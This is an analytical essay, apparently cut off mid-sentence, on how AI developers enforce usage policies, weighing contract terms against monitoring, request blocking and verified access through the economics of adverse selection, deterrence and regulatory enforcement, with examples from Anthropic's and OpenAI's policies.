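# Adverse Selection in AI Usage Policies: When Technical Controls Work Better Than Contract Terms

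## Usage policies and the meaning of adverse selection

A usage policy is the part of an AI developer's terms that lists what people may not do with its models. Some developers call it an acceptable use policy. It usually prohibits crimes such as fraud and hacking, along with some lawful activities the developer objects to, such as using its models' outputs to train a rival model.

A list of prohibitions does little by itself. To enforce it, a developer can rely on users' promises to obey, watch for breaches and close accounts, block forbidden requests as they arrive, or check who users are before unlocking the riskier abilities. These methods stop different people, but they also burden users who would have obeyed anyway, some of whom will leave if the burden is heavy enough. Economists call it adverse selection when a market's terms drive out good participants faster than bad ones. This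 describes only some of the problems with usage policies.

### Whom a policy binds

Usage policies bind people through contract. Klyman (2024) explains in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* that developers write the restrictions into their terms of service or, for models that anyone can download, into a copyright licence. Klyman distinguishes these rules for users from a model behaviour policy, which governs how the model itself responds. For example, a developer may train a model to be polite without forbidding users to ask it to be rude.

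In its consumer terms, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, makes compliance a condition of access and holds the account holder responsible for everything that happens under the account. Business use involves more parties. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* counts as "users" the people on its own apps, the businesses that build on its programming interface, customers who reach Claude through a cloud provider or reseller, and the end users of those businesses' products, who may never have seen an Anthropic document.

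Suppose a software firm rents Claude through Amazon's cloud service, AWS, builds a coding assistant on it and sells the assistant to a bank. Under the August 2025 terms in AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*, the firm contracts directly with Anthropic, and both the firm and its users must follow the usage policy. The firm is responsible for all activity under its account. It must cooperate with Anthropic's reasonable questions about its identity and its use of the service, and it must defend Anthropic against third-party claims arising from its users' violations. Anthropic may suspend the firm over a single user's conduct. AWS (2025) adds its own policy, which also covers models from other companies. A bank employee who uses the assistant is therefore subject to Anthropic's rules, Amazon's rules and probably the firm's own, and may not have read any of them.

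Developers can extend the promise down this chain more easily than they can see what customers are doing. In an archived version of its *Service Specific Terms*, Anthropic stated that hosting Claude on Amazon's and Google's clouds gave it no access to customers' content there. Under earlier terms for Google's cloud, it received data such as the volume of a customer's use, but not the content (Anthropic, 2024). This has begun to change, as AWS requires customers to opt into data sharing before they can call Claude Fable 5 through its Bedrock service. Cloud providers could in principle enforce the policies themselves, but in 2024 Klyman found little evidence that they had built the tools to do so. Amazon was then distributing models from seven developers, whose policies differed widely.

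### From the 2024 survey to the policies now in force

Klyman collected the policies of 30 developers as they stood in April 2024 and coded every distinct prohibition, which produced 127 categories. Anthropic's policy contained 69 of them, OpenAI's contained 46, and that of the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates contained 6. Misinformation appeared in 26 policies and weapons in only 7. The raw counts exaggerate the differences somewhat, because all 30 developers also banned illegal content in general, which can cover many uses that a short list doesn't name.

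Developers disclosed much less about how they enforced these rules. Of 14 developers whose transparency reports Klyman cites, 10 disclosed some high-level detail about enforcement, 8 disclosed whether users could appeal, and 7 disclosed whether users received a justification. Google disclosed that it had taken no enforcement action under its generative AI policy. An earlier post by Klyman, based on a 2023 index of ten leading developers, reported that only three disclosed how they enforced their policies and only two gave users any justification when they did. Klyman suspected that some firms published policies for public relations, since an unenforced policy costs nothing.

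Usage policies have become more explicit about enforcement since 2024. Anthropic's current policy, which took effect on 12 November 2026, contains prohibitions that apply to everyone, requirements for high-risk uses, and further guidelines for products such as public chatbots and services for minors. Under the high-risk requirements, a qualified person must review Claude's advice on, for example, a medical treatment or a loan before anyone acts on it. *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026) counts 15 sections of universal prohibitions, up from 14 in the September 2025 version. The change to enforcement is more consequential. Anthropic previously reserved the right to act if it learned of a violation, but it now acts if it suspects one. It has also added warnings and limits as milder penalties than suspension and termination.

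OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, are shorter and apply to all the company's products. OpenAI can grant a specific partner an exception for a specific use, and users can appeal against enforcement they think is mistaken. The changelog shows that OpenAI required developers to register their applications until November 2022, then replaced registration with a mixture of automated and manual monitoring. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) summarises the latest revision, which sets out approval requirements for national security and law enforcement uses, and for intermediaries that give third parties direct access to the company's models.

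### One rule under four controls

The rule against breaking into other people's computers shows how much the choice of control matters. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compared the terms of five providers as of November 2025 and found that Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek had a category for such break-ins, while Google and xAI did not. OpenAI prohibits the "breach of another's system or property" in a single line. Anthropic lists eight forbidden activities, including finding or exploiting vulnerabilities without the system owner's authorisation, and exempts security work that the owner has authorised.

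That exemption creates the difficulty. A penetration tester, whom a company pays to attack its own systems, may send a model the same request as a criminal hacker. Such requests are dual-use, meaning that they can serve legitimate or harmful ends. Only the tester has the company's permission, but that permission is in a document the model never receives.

A contractual control relies on the user's promise and the legal or commercial consequences of breaking it. It can be precise here because the clause can make authorisation the condition of use, so the tester, who has a signed letter from the client, loses only the time it takes to read the terms. The intruder accepts the same terms and ignores them unless the likely penalty outweighs the gain.

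Detection means that the developer monitors use for signs of violation and responds with a warning, a limit, a suspension or a report. It can draw on an account's history, and a week of activity against forty unrelated companies reveals much more than a single question about a software flaw. But the response comes after the model has already helped, perhaps after the first break-in. The developer will also sometimes suspend a legitimate tester in the middle of a job, because testing systems for many clients can look like breaking into them.

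A developer can block a request or an answer as it happens, either by training the model to refuse or by running a separate classifier, a program that labels requests, answers or accounts as allowed or suspect. A block works as well on an anonymous user with no assets as on a bank, which is not true of any contract clause. But it cannot take the tester's letter of authorisation into account, so unless the conversation holds some other clue, the tester and the intruder get the same refusal. Anthropic more or less concedes this in its policy, which tells users that being blocked does not by itself indicate a violation.

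Verified access gives users wider capabilities after checks on their identity, institution or purpose. For example, security professionals can apply for adjusted safeguards through Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. These checks can provide information about the user that the classifier lacks. They also add paperwork and delay, and an honest freelancer may have more trouble proving a purpose than a large firm does. Intruders can also lie on their applications.

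Detection, blocking and verified access are technical controls because the developer builds them into the model or service and they work whether or not the user agrees to them. In practice, they are less clearly separate from the contract. Anthropic's right to suspend an account comes from its terms, and users have a reason to apply to a verification programme only because it lifts a block.

### Lemons, insurance and hidden behaviour

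The standard account of adverse selection comes from *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970). The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2001), which gave Akerlof a share of that year's economics prize, described the article as probably the most important single contribution to the literature on the subject. The owner of a used car learns over time whether it is good or a "lemon", but buyers cannot tell, so good and bad cars must sell at the same price. Owners of good cars keep them because that price is too low, which lowers the average quality of the cars for sale.

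Akerlof's model shows that adverse selection can stop trade entirely. Suppose the quality x of the cars is spread evenly between 0 and 2. An owner values a car at x and a buyer values it at 1.5x, so both could gain from a sale. At a price p (up to 2), owners offer only the cars with quality below p, and the average quality on offer is p/2. That average car is worth 1.5 × p/2, or 0.75p, to a buyer. This is always less than p, so no cars sell at any price. The market fails because owners know more than buyers. Akerlof shows that the cars would sell if owners knew as little as buyers.

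Insurance is a closer parallel to an AI service because the uninformed side sets the terms and the informed side decides whether to stay. Akerlof explains why insurers do not simply raise the price of medical cover for people over 65 until it matches the risk. Each increase drives away people who feel well, so the remaining buyers are increasingly those who are sure they will need the policy, and the higher price no longer covers the insurer's costs.

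Moral hazard differs from adverse selection in that the insured person changes behaviour after buying the policy, taking less care because the insurer will pay and cannot watch. Writers have not always separated the two. Akerlof notes in a footnote that an earlier article by the economist Kenneth Arrow stressed moral hazard rather than adverse selection, and that moral hazard in a broad sense includes both. The distinction matters for usage policies because the two problems need different remedies. An intruder who poses as a penetration tester to get access has a hidden type, and the remedy is better screening before access is granted. A real tester who gets access honestly and later exceeds the client's permission is a case of moral hazard. Screening would not have caught this, so the developer has to monitor what people do after they get access.

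### Two claims that sound alike

A usage policy causes adverse selection only if it changes the mix of users. People who say that usage policies suffer from adverse selection may mean only that honest users obey them and criminals do not, which is a claim about whom a rule restrains. Suppose ten of a developer's thousand users are intruders, and the developer adds a clause against intrusion. If the ten ignore it and the other 990 behave as before, the clause has failed completely, but there has been no adverse selection because the mix of users is the same.

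The second claim is that the burden of a rule changes who remains a user. Some honest security testers, tired of refusals or worried about suspension, switch to another model, while the intruders tolerate the burden and stay. The rule has therefore raised the share of intruders among users. This is adverse selection in the strict sense, and it takes more to bring about. The developer must be unable to tell the two groups apart, or it would spare the testers the burden. The burden must also be greater for the testers than for the intruders, relative to what each group gets from the service, and the testers must have somewhere else to go.

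The first claim has at least informed opinion behind it. Klyman judges that usage policies may restrain corporate users, which are wary of legal risk, but are unlikely to change the average individual's behaviour much. This limited effect on individuals is less worrying than it sounds because most of them, as Klyman also points out, have no interest in producing forbidden content.

Evidence for the second claim is thinner. Klyman suggests that cautious company lawyers could steer clients towards models without use restrictions, which would be textbook adverse selection, but offers this as a possible reason why some developers publish no policy, not as a measured effect. In one study that Klyman cites, none of seven major developers gave researchers a comprehensive exemption, and more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter against disproportionate enforcement. Davidson and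 colleagues found terms vague enough to leave legitimate security researchers unsure what they may do. This evidence documents a burden on compliant users but does not measure how many of them left.

Technical controls may create a greater risk of adverse selection, in the strict sense, than contract terms do, even where they are far better at stopping intruders. Blocks, mistaken suspensions and identity checks inconvenience honest users, which gives them more reason to leave than a bare contract clause that doesn't affect most of them. The risk is smaller if the same controls also drive intruders away, and finding out which effect is larger requires measuring both.

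### A precedent from online trust certificates

Researchers rarely measure adverse selection, because they have to observe what market participants cannot. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, found a setting where this was possible. Websites could pay an organisation such as TRUSTe for a seal certifying their privacy practices. A seal is evidence that a site is trustworthy only if trustworthy sites obtain it more often than untrustworthy ones do, so Edelman tested whether they did. In symbols, with s for having the seal and t for being trustworthy, the condition is P(s|t) > P(s|not t), or equivalently, that sites with the seal are trustworthy more often than sites without it.

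Edelman assessed which sites deserved trust using data from the company SiteAdvisor. Its automated systems visited websites, entered a different email address in each sign-up form to measure the junk mail that followed, and installed downloads on isolated virtual computers to check for spyware. Edelman matched these results to the sites that held seals among roughly half a million of the most popular sites.

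| Seal | Untrustworthy sites with the seal | Untrustworthy sites without it |
|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe | 50 of 924 (5.4%) | 13,148 of 528,457 (2.5%) |
| BBBOnLine | 3 of 287 (1.0%) | 13,196 of 529,094 (2.5%) |

Sites with the TRUSTe seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. The result held when Edelman controlled for a site's popularity and type, and when he looked only at sites with downloads or sign-up forms, which have more ways to fail an automated test. The problem also seems to have developed gradually. None of TRUSTe's 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of its 1,554 members in January 2006, although Edelman had to judge the earlier members by their later conduct.

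Edelman attributes this to TRUSTe relying mainly on applicants' assessments of themselves and hardly ever revoking a seal; one of its fact sheets recorded two revocations in ten years. BBBOnLine, a rival scheme from the Better Business Bureau, examined applicants in more detail and required a satisfactory record of handling complaints. Its members did better than average, but only three of them were bad sites, and the difference was not statistically significant. The scrutiny was slow, and the scheme had issued only 631 certificates before it closed to new applicants.

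The study has weaknesses. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. SiteAdvisor also tested for junk mail and spyware, which TRUSTe's rules at the time did not restrict, so a site could meet every certification requirement and still count as untrustworthy. TRUSTe (2006) rejected the conclusion when an early version circulated, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every successful applicant had to change something first. This shows that certification required something of applicants, but it does not address how certified sites compared with uncertified ones.

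Edelman's finding may apply only partly to usage policies. Site owners chose to seek TRUSTe's seal, and dishonest ones had a particular reason to want it because it made customers trust them. Every user has to accept a usage policy to get access, so acceptance doesn't distinguish one user from another or give third parties a reason to trust them. It also leaves no group of users outside the policy to compare with Edelman's uncertified sites. Any selection has to happen through people leaving or never signing up, and a developer's records of its current users won't show those people. Verified access is much closer to Edelman's case because users apply for it and benefit from it, and a programme that takes applicants at their word would run the same risk as TRUSTe.

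## Estimating which users a rule will deter

To predict how a rule will change the mix of users, a developer first has to estimate whom the rule will stop. Economists have a standard method for this, developed to study crime. In *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, Becker (1974) argued that a person offends if they expect to gain more from the offence than from spending the same time and resources on something else. On this view, criminals have the same basic motives as everyone else but face different benefits and costs, so a theory of criminal behaviour does not need special accounts of psychological inadequacy or inherited traits.

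### The deterrence formula

Applied to an AI service, Becker's reasoning implies that a user will break a rule when

b − p·s − e > a

Here b is the user's expected gain from breaking the rule, p is the chance of getting caught, and s is the loss that anyone can actually impose on a user who is caught. The variable e is the effort and expense of evading the developer's controls, and a is the value of the user's best alternative, which might be another model, another method or honest work. If a user could face several penalties, p·s is the sum of each penalty multiplied by its probability, since a developer that suspends half of its violators may sue hardly any of them.

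Becker wrote the theory in terms of utility, which allows for people who like or dislike risk. The dollar version assumes that users are risk-neutral, meaning they treat a 5% chance of losing $2 million the same as a certain loss of $100,000.

*Law, public enforcement of* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2008), a survey of the economics of enforcement, gives the ideal fine as the harm divided by the chance of detection, when that chance is fixed. If a violation does $50,000 of harm and the enforcer catches one violator in twenty, the fine should be $1 million. A hard-to-detect offence therefore needs a fine many times larger than the harm, and plenty of offenders couldn't pay it.

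### Users with little to lose

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) models how people behave when they can't pay for all the harm they might cause. Someone with $30,000 in assets treats an accident that creates $100,000 of liability like one that creates $30,000, because they lose everything in either case. In Shavell's model of strict liability, people with sufficiently low assets take no care to avoid harming others. Above that level, people with more assets take more care.

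A user's assets therefore cap s. A clause setting damages at $1 million deters a user who can lose only $200 no more than a clause setting them at $200. Polinsky and Shavell add that people hide wealth by hoarding cash, passing assets to relatives or moving money offshore, so the cap may be lower than a user's true assets.

A user is judgment-proof, in the broad sense, if nobody can collect from them, whether because they are anonymous, have no assets or are out of legal reach. In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan object to grouping these cases together. They separate the "disappearing defendant", whom nobody catches, from the person who gets caught but cannot pay. Checking identities can help a developer deal with disappearing defendants, but it doesn't help anyone collect from users who cannot pay.

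Shavell considers several remedies, each with a counterpart among AI controls. One is to require a minimum level of assets before anyone may take part in a risky activity, but this excludes good participants as well as bad ones. Shavell's example is a chemical plant where an accident could cause losses of several million dollars but is so unlikely that the expected loss is only about $100,000. Requiring operators to own $2 million would shut out some who would willingly have paid the $100,000. A developer that served only large, well-funded companies would make the same mistake by shutting out legitimate freelance security testers.

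Another remedy is to make a richer party liable if it can control the person who causes the harm. Developers do something similar when they hold a business responsible for its end users. Shavell also considers direct regulation of safety, which requires precautions in advance and so doesn't depend on anyone's ability to pay afterwards. Blocking has the same advantage. But Shavell notes that regulation works only as well as the authority can specify what to require, and blocking shares that weakness.

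### A worked example

In an illustrative case, a software firm could gain $50,000 by breaking a usage policy, perhaps by training a rival product on a model's outputs. It has a 5% chance of getting caught, in which case a lawsuit and lost contracts would cost it $2 million. Its expected loss is 0.05 × $2 million, or $100,000, which is twice the gain, so the firm obeys even though it would probably not be caught.

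A fraud ring could also gain $50,000 from the model. The developer's chance of catching the ring, p, is 0.5, ten times its chance of catching the firm. But the developer doesn't know who the members are and can only close their account, which is worth $200. The ring's expected loss is $100, so it goes ahead and expects to net $49,900. Even if the developer caught every such ring, the expected loss would be only $200.

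This assumes the developer closes the account after the ring has collected its money. A faster suspension would also reduce b, so detection would start to work like a block.

Now suppose the developer blocks fraudulent requests. The ring's chance of success falls to 10%, and it has to spend $3,000 on extra effort. Its expected gain is now $5,000, which leaves $1,900 after subtracting the $3,000 and the $100 expected loss. The ring would carry on if it had no alternative, but if a weaker model with no such block offers it $20,000 after costs, it will move there. Assuming that the harm to victims is proportional to the ring's gain, total harm falls by 60%, while the developer's records would show the ring's fraud disappearing entirely.

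The weaker model also limits what a stricter block can achieve. The ring leaves once its chance of success falls below about 46%, because at that point it expects to make $20,000 (0.462 × $50,000 minus $3,100 in costs), the same as with the weaker model. Tightening the block further has no more effect on this ring and may well refuse additional honest customers. It could still be worth doing if other criminals have no good substitute for the model.

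### Certainty and severity

In the formula, doubling the chance of punishment has the same effect as doubling the punishment. Becker knew that people with judicial experience thought the probability mattered more. His theory could fit their view only by assuming that offenders like taking risks. Polinsky and Shavell suggest other reasons why long prison sentences in particular might add little deterrence. Criminals may heavily discount the future, and the first years in prison may be the worst.

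In *Deterrence*, a review of research on crime, Nagin concludes that the certainty of being caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment. In Florida, penalties rise sharply when offenders turn 18 and move to adult courts, but a study Nagin cites found no significant drop in offending at that age. California's "three strikes" law did have an effect. People with two strikes, who faced 25 years or more for a third, had arrest rates about 20% lower than a comparable group with one. Nagin notes that the cost of so much imprisonment probably far exceeded the benefit.

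The evidence that policing deters crime is stronger. When terrorism alerts in Washington, D.C. increased the police presence around the National Mall by a reported 50%, crime there fell significantly. In a randomised experiment in high-crime places, doubling patrols reduced crime calls by 6% to 13%. Nagin thinks police deter mainly as "sentinels" whose presence prevents an offence, and finds only limited evidence that arresting people afterwards deters others.

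Detecting misuse and then suspending the user resembles an arrest, whereas blocking is closer to a sentinel because it prevents the offence. The comparison is loose, since a block removes an opportunity and doesn't need to frighten anyone. Research on street crime may also apply less well to online services. When German soldiers arrested the entire Danish police force in September 1944, robbery rose sharply, but fraud was less affected. Much of the misuse that AI developers worry about looks more like fraud than robbery.

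The certainty of a consequence deters people only if it is unpleasant. Nagin describes an experiment in which people who owed court fines became much more likely to pay when they faced a short, imminent jail term.

Firms show a similar pattern. *Regulation enforcement* reports that mines did not improve safety between 2004 and 2009 when only penalties rose, but had significantly fewer accidents when inspections increased at the higher penalty rates. This fits the formula, which multiplies p by s, so raising one has little effect while the other is close to zero.

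Researchers are less sure how much the speed of punishment matters. Tyler (2025) ranks it behind likelihood and ahead of severity. Nagin says that speed has received far less study and that its effect is ambiguous even in theory, because some people would rather get a punishment over with. Suspending violators early leaves them less time to profit, which gives a developer a simpler reason to act quickly.

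### Six types of user

The formula gives different answers for different users. The table shows which term each control changes for six types.

| User | Contract | Detection | Blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless user | Nothing, if unread | Raises perceived p after a warning | Cuts b |
| Compliant firm | Raises s | Raises p, but mistakes add a cost to staying | Cuts b, but can also obstruct lawful work |
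| Opportunistic firm | Raises s | Raises p | Cuts b and raises e |
| Anonymous criminal | Almost nothing | Raises p, with s capped at the account's value | Cuts b and raises e |
| State-backed organisation | Almost nothing | Raises p and e, with s still low | Cuts b and raises e, which it can often afford |
| Thief of someone else's credentials | Raises s for the owner, not the thief | Raises p, with s close to zero | Cuts b, unless the account has wider access |

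Careless users break rules without weighing the consequences. For example, a loan officer might act on Claude's assessment of an applicant without knowing that human review is required. A heavier penalty in the terms won't change this behaviour, but a warning on the screen might.

A compliant firm and an opportunistic one may sign the same contract and have the same assets, but they behave differently when they think they can get away with a violation. Threatening the compliant firm takes few enforcement resources because the enforcer seldom has to carry out the threat. In a study of American water pollution, Shimshack and Ward (2018) found that an additional sanction deterred ten times as many violations when regulators aimed it at infrequent violators. The difference arose because threatening these violators required fewer sanctions, not because they were more responsive to the threat.

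Admati, Pfleiderer and Atkinson (2026) point to abundant evidence that law enforcement often fails to deter corporations from breaking the law and causing serious harm. An opportunistic firm's large assets raise the ceiling on s, but they don't ensure that anyone will detect a violation or impose a penalty that large.

For a state-backed organisation, b may be intelligence or a strategic advantage, which is hard to express in dollars. Such an organisation can pay for evasion that would bankrupt a small fraud ring, and a foreign court is unlikely to collect damages from it. Whether blocking stops it depends heavily on a, especially on how good a model it can get elsewhere.

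The contract binds the account's owner rather than the thief, and under terms like Anthropic's, the owner may be responsible for the thief's violations. This resembles Shavell's remedy of extending liability to a party with assets and some control. It gives the owner a reason to guard the credentials, which raises the thief's e. A block applies to the thief's requests as it would to the owner's, but the thief also gets any wider capabilities the owner unlocked by passing checks.

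People can move between these types. For example, a penetration tester may start out honest and later exceed the client's permission. A single large company may also employ both careless people and thieves.

### Mistakes and misjudged risks

Enforcers make mistakes, and both kinds weaken deterrence. Polinsky and Shavell let ε₁ be the chance of clearing a guilty person who comes under investigation, and ε₂ the chance of punishing an innocent one. With a fine of s, a person then violates only if

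b > (1 − ε₁ − ε₂)·p·s

Clearing the guilty lowers the expected penalty for breaking a rule. Punishing the innocent also weakens deterrence, because people who may be punished anyway have less to gain by obeying. In the worked example, suppose investigators clear 30% of guilty firms and punish 20% of innocent ones. Violating the rule then adds only $50,000 to the firm's expected loss. This equals its gain from violating, so it no longer has a financial reason to obey.

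Polinsky and Shavell also note that mistaken punishment discourages people from useful activities. This links deterrence to adverse selection, because a developer that mistakenly suspends honest security testers can lose some of them and also weaken the deterrent against bad users.

Another objection to the formula is that users don't know p. Polinsky and Shavell accept this and say that predictions should use the probability people perceive. The software firm in the example obeys only if it thinks its chance of getting caught is above 2.5%. If it believes the chance is 1%, it will break the rule, even though the developer's true detection rate is 5%.

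A 2013 review by Nagin, quoted in the blog Exploring the Problem Space (2022), reported that experienced offenders perceive a lower risk of punishment than novices and people who have never offended. If the same is true of AI users, a warning about enforcement will worry honest customers more than experienced offenders. A change in perceived risk also doesn't always change behaviour. In one study that Nagin reviews, young men's estimates of their chance of going to jail for car theft rose by 5.2 percentage points when they reached the age of adult responsibility, but the study found no convincing change in the offences they reported.

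A developer can try to raise perceived p by publicising its enforcement. Shimshack and Ward (2005) found that fining one polluting plant also makes the regulator more credible to other plants. The effect may not last, however. *Residual Deterrence* (Dilmé and Garrett, 2017) starts from the finding that publicised enforcement successes reduce offending only temporarily.

### Habit, norms and reputation

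Many people obey rules without estimating what they would gain or lose by breaking them. Polinsky and Shavell say moral rules work partly through guilt and pride and partly through other people's approval, and are a partial substitute for law enforcement. They expect these rules to fail where the private gain is large or where other people are unlikely to notice the violation. Both conditions can apply to an anonymous fraud ring.

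Reputation is easier to fit into the formula. Nagin suggests that certainty matters so much partly because someone who is arrested can lose the good opinion of friends and family, as well as social and economic standing, regardless of the sentence. Similarly, a company that loses its account for fraud may lose customers who hear about it. This possible loss increases s for a firm with a reputation to protect, but adds almost nothing for someone using a false name.

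Becker allowed for norms by including a person's willingness to commit an illegal act among the variables that determine the number of offences. One could also subtract a moral cost from b. But an economist who chooses the size of that cost after seeing what people did can explain any behaviour, so the formula is more useful for comparing controls than for predicting how many people will obey. For example, it can show that raising damages won't affect the fraud ring, but not how many customers are honest.

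### Why firms comply when fines are small

Environmental regulators are a difficult test for the formula. *Regulatory Dealing* reports that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rarely pursues the violations it observes and that the expected penalty is small compared with the cost of compliance, yet firms comply much of the time. Economists call this the Harrington paradox, after Winston Harrington, who in 1988 proposed an explanation that doesn't rely on norms.

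In Harrington's model, the regulator divides firms into two groups. It rarely inspects the first group and imposes low fines on it, but inspects the second group often and imposes high fines. A firm in the first group that is caught violating moves to the second, and it can return only if an inspector finds it complying. A firm in the second group therefore complies partly to avoid the fine and partly to return to the first group.

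Cason and Gangadharan (2006) tested this mechanism in a laboratory in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*. In the first group, the chance of inspection was 20% and the fine was 50 experimental dollars, so the expected fine was 10. In the second, the chance was 50% and the fine was 300, so the expected fine was 150. In one version of the game, complying cost 200, so someone who thought only about the current round would violate in both groups.

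The answer changes when participants look ahead. The threat then works because complying in the second group offers a realistic way back to the first. Each round had a 90% chance of leading to another, and a participant in the second group who passed an inspection had a 90% chance of returning to the first. Under these conditions, someone who starts in the second group and violates in every round has an expected total cost of 1,500. Complying in the second group and violating in the first costs about 877. But if passing an inspection brings only a 10% chance of release, this mixed strategy costs about 1,737, and it is better to violate in every round.

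The 114 student participants responded in the predicted direction, but less sharply. In the version with a 90% chance of release, the theory predicted that everyone in the second group would comply and nobody in the first would. The actual compliance rates were 63% in the second group and 11% in the first. Cason and Gangadharan explain the gap between theory and results by assuming that people choose the more profitable option more often, but not always. Even in theory, the scheme doesn't produce full compliance, since firms with moderate costs obey only while under scrutiny.

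Real regulators use a similar approach. The EPA designates serious or repeat air polluters as "high priority violators", which brings more inspections and larger fines. Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2018), in *Escalation of Scrutiny*, describe a Texas oil refinery that got this status after a leak in 2011. When it had another minor release the next year, the regulator doubled the fine. The refinery invested in pollution controls and returned to normal scrutiny in 2013. Using data on American industrial plants, Blundell and colleagues estimated that the status alone costs a plant as much as a fine of $10,900 per quarter. In their simulations, removing the escalation of fines while keeping total fines constant raised pollution damage by 167%.

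Some researchers dispute Harrington's explanation, and some doubt that there is a paradox at all. *Regulatory Dealing* proposes that the agency tolerates some violations in exchange for better compliance elsewhere. Nyborg and Telle (2006) examined Norwegian enforcement in *Firms’ Compliance to Environmental Regulation* and found less of a puzzle than they expected. Minor violations were common and regulators were lax about them, while serious violations were rarer and carried a credible threat of harsh punishment. The ordinary deterrence formula predicts this pattern.

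An AI developer could apply Harrington's mechanism by limiting an account after a violation, watching it more closely and restoring full access after a period of good behaviour. Anthropic's new warnings and limits would allow this. A permanent ban removes the violator but offers no reward for reform. The mechanism should work best on firms that value their accounts and cannot easily change identity. In Cason and Gangadharan's game, a violator who could always return to the first group by taking a new name would face an expected fine of only 10 per round, plus the cost of the new name. A criminal who can replace a suspended account cheaply is in much the same position.

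## Writing contract terms, and whom they bind

The clauses around the usage policy partly determine how much a contract restrains a firm that values its account. A developer needs terms that specify who pays when someone breaks a rule, what customers must disclose, and whether a customer's own customers must make the same promises.

### What a clause can do

A contract clause at least tells people what the AI developer expects. Suppose a software firm builds a loan-assessment tool on Claude and sells it to a lender. A compliance officer who knows that loan recommendations need human review can appoint a reviewer and write a procedure, even if no one threatens to sue. But someone has to read the terms. *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (Newman and Sawicki, 2026) cites a large study in which only 0.2% of internet users clicked through to the terms.

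A clause can also justify a suspension. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), which cover individuals rather than businesses, allow the company to suspend access at any time without notice, so it hardly needs a usage policy to close a personal account lawfully. The policy still helps users predict what will get them suspended and gives them a basis for an appeal.

Other clauses determine who bears losses. Under the same terms, Anthropic owes a user no more than $100 or the previous six months' fees, whichever is greater. The user must indemnify Anthropic, covering its losses and legal fees, for claims that arise from an actual or alleged breach. Newman and Sawicki examined the terms of 86 generative AI tools and found that nearly all of them let the developer demand compensation from users who infringe someone's copyright, even unknowingly.

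If a customer has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a $500,000 claim, the indemnity costs a solvent firm an average of $500 a year and costs a judgment-proof fraud ring nothing. The burden falls on the better customers, which is how adverse selection arises, although few businesses would change supplier over $500 a year. A small firm that one claim could bankrupt has more reason to switch.

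A contract can also give the developer a right to information. The AWS terms, for example, require customers to answer Anthropic's reasonable questions about their use of Claude. A full audit clause would go further by letting an inspector check the lender's files for evidence that somebody reviewed each refusal. This would raise the chance of catching a violation that leaves no trace in the developer's own records, but it would also take up honest customers' time and expose their confidential files.

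Finally, the developer can require customers to pass duties on to their own customers. The software firm promises that its customers will follow the usage policy, then writes the same duty into its contract with the lender. If it forgets to, the lender may never have agreed to the policy, and the developer has a contractual claim only against the software firm.

Developers can usually change any of these clauses without the customer's agreement. Newman and Sawicki found that the overwhelming majority of the terms they studied allowed the provider, but not the user, to make changes at any time. This lets a developer close a loophole quickly, but a customer who builds a product around today's rules has no assurance that they will last.

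### Rules that depend on facts the model cannot see

Some rules depend on what people do after the model has answered, so a block cannot enforce them. Anthropic has several in its requirements for high-risk uses, which cover recommendations about individuals in eleven areas, including medicine, credit, insurance, housing and employment. A qualified person with the authority to change the recommendation must meaningfully review it before a business acts on it or passes it on as advice. The reviewer needs training or experience in the field, and a licence if the law requires one. The business must also tell the affected individual that AI helped produce the advice or decision.

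The table gives examples from the usage policy, including two from outside these review and disclosure rules.

| Rule | Fact that decides whether the user complied | Who knows it |
|---|---|---|
| A qualified person reviews a loan refusal | Whether the reviewer read it and could change it | The lender |
| The applicant learns that AI was involved | What the lender told the applicant | The lender and the applicant |
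| An insurer may pay a claim without review, but only if the decision wholly favours the customer | Whether the insurer paid in full | The insurer and the customer |
| Nobody may track a person without consent | Whether the person agreed | The tracker and the person |
| Dangerous machinery has safety limits that work independently of Claude | How the operator built and configured it | The operator |

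Suppose two insurers send Claude identical claim files and get identical draft refusals. At one, an experienced adjuster checks the draft. At the other, software sends it straight to the customer. Only the second insurer has broken the rule, but a block would have to stop both or neither. Claude could ask whether someone will review the draft, but a careless insurer could answer yes. Detection is only slightly better, because a developer might suspect an insurer that issues 10,000 refusals an hour but would still need to find out what happened in the insurer's office.

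The disclosure requirement helps a little because people who know AI was involved can complain. But Anthropic doesn't require a business to name Anthropic or Claude, so a rejected borrower who suspects no person reviewed the decision may not know which developer to tell.

The machinery rule is unusual because it is a contract term that requires a technical control. The equipment, or a controller that does not depend on the model's output, must keep speed, force and similar quantities within safe limits. A qualified person must also be able to stop the machine at any time. Anthropic can't install these safeguards in a customer's factory, but it can make them a condition of using Claude there.

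Other developers have similar rules. Davidson and colleagues found that in November 2025 every provider they studied except DeepSeek had specific requirements for high-stakes uses. OpenAI's requirement for human review covered migration and critical infrastructure as well as the more familiar areas of credit, housing and employment.

Contracts also suit these rules because the organisations that refuse loans or insurance claims in large numbers are mostly identifiable businesses with assets, and many need a licence to operate. They have more to lose from breaking a contract than a fraud ring does. But an opportunistic lender that saves money by skipping the review may have almost no chance of getting caught.

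### Whether a developer could win in court

In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2025), legal scholars Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley doubt that developers could enforce many of their terms. At the time of their review, developers had suspended accounts and threatened legal action, but none had sued for damages or an injunction over a breach.

Copying a conventional computer program without permission infringes its owner's copyright, so the owner can attach conditions to that permission. Henderson and Lemley think AI developers probably have no comparable copyright. A model's outputs have no human author. Its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns a request into an answer, come from an automated training process and do not express a programmer's ideas as source code does. The developer usually doesn't own the training data either. It may own the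 copyright in the software that runs the model, but users can replace that software with their own.

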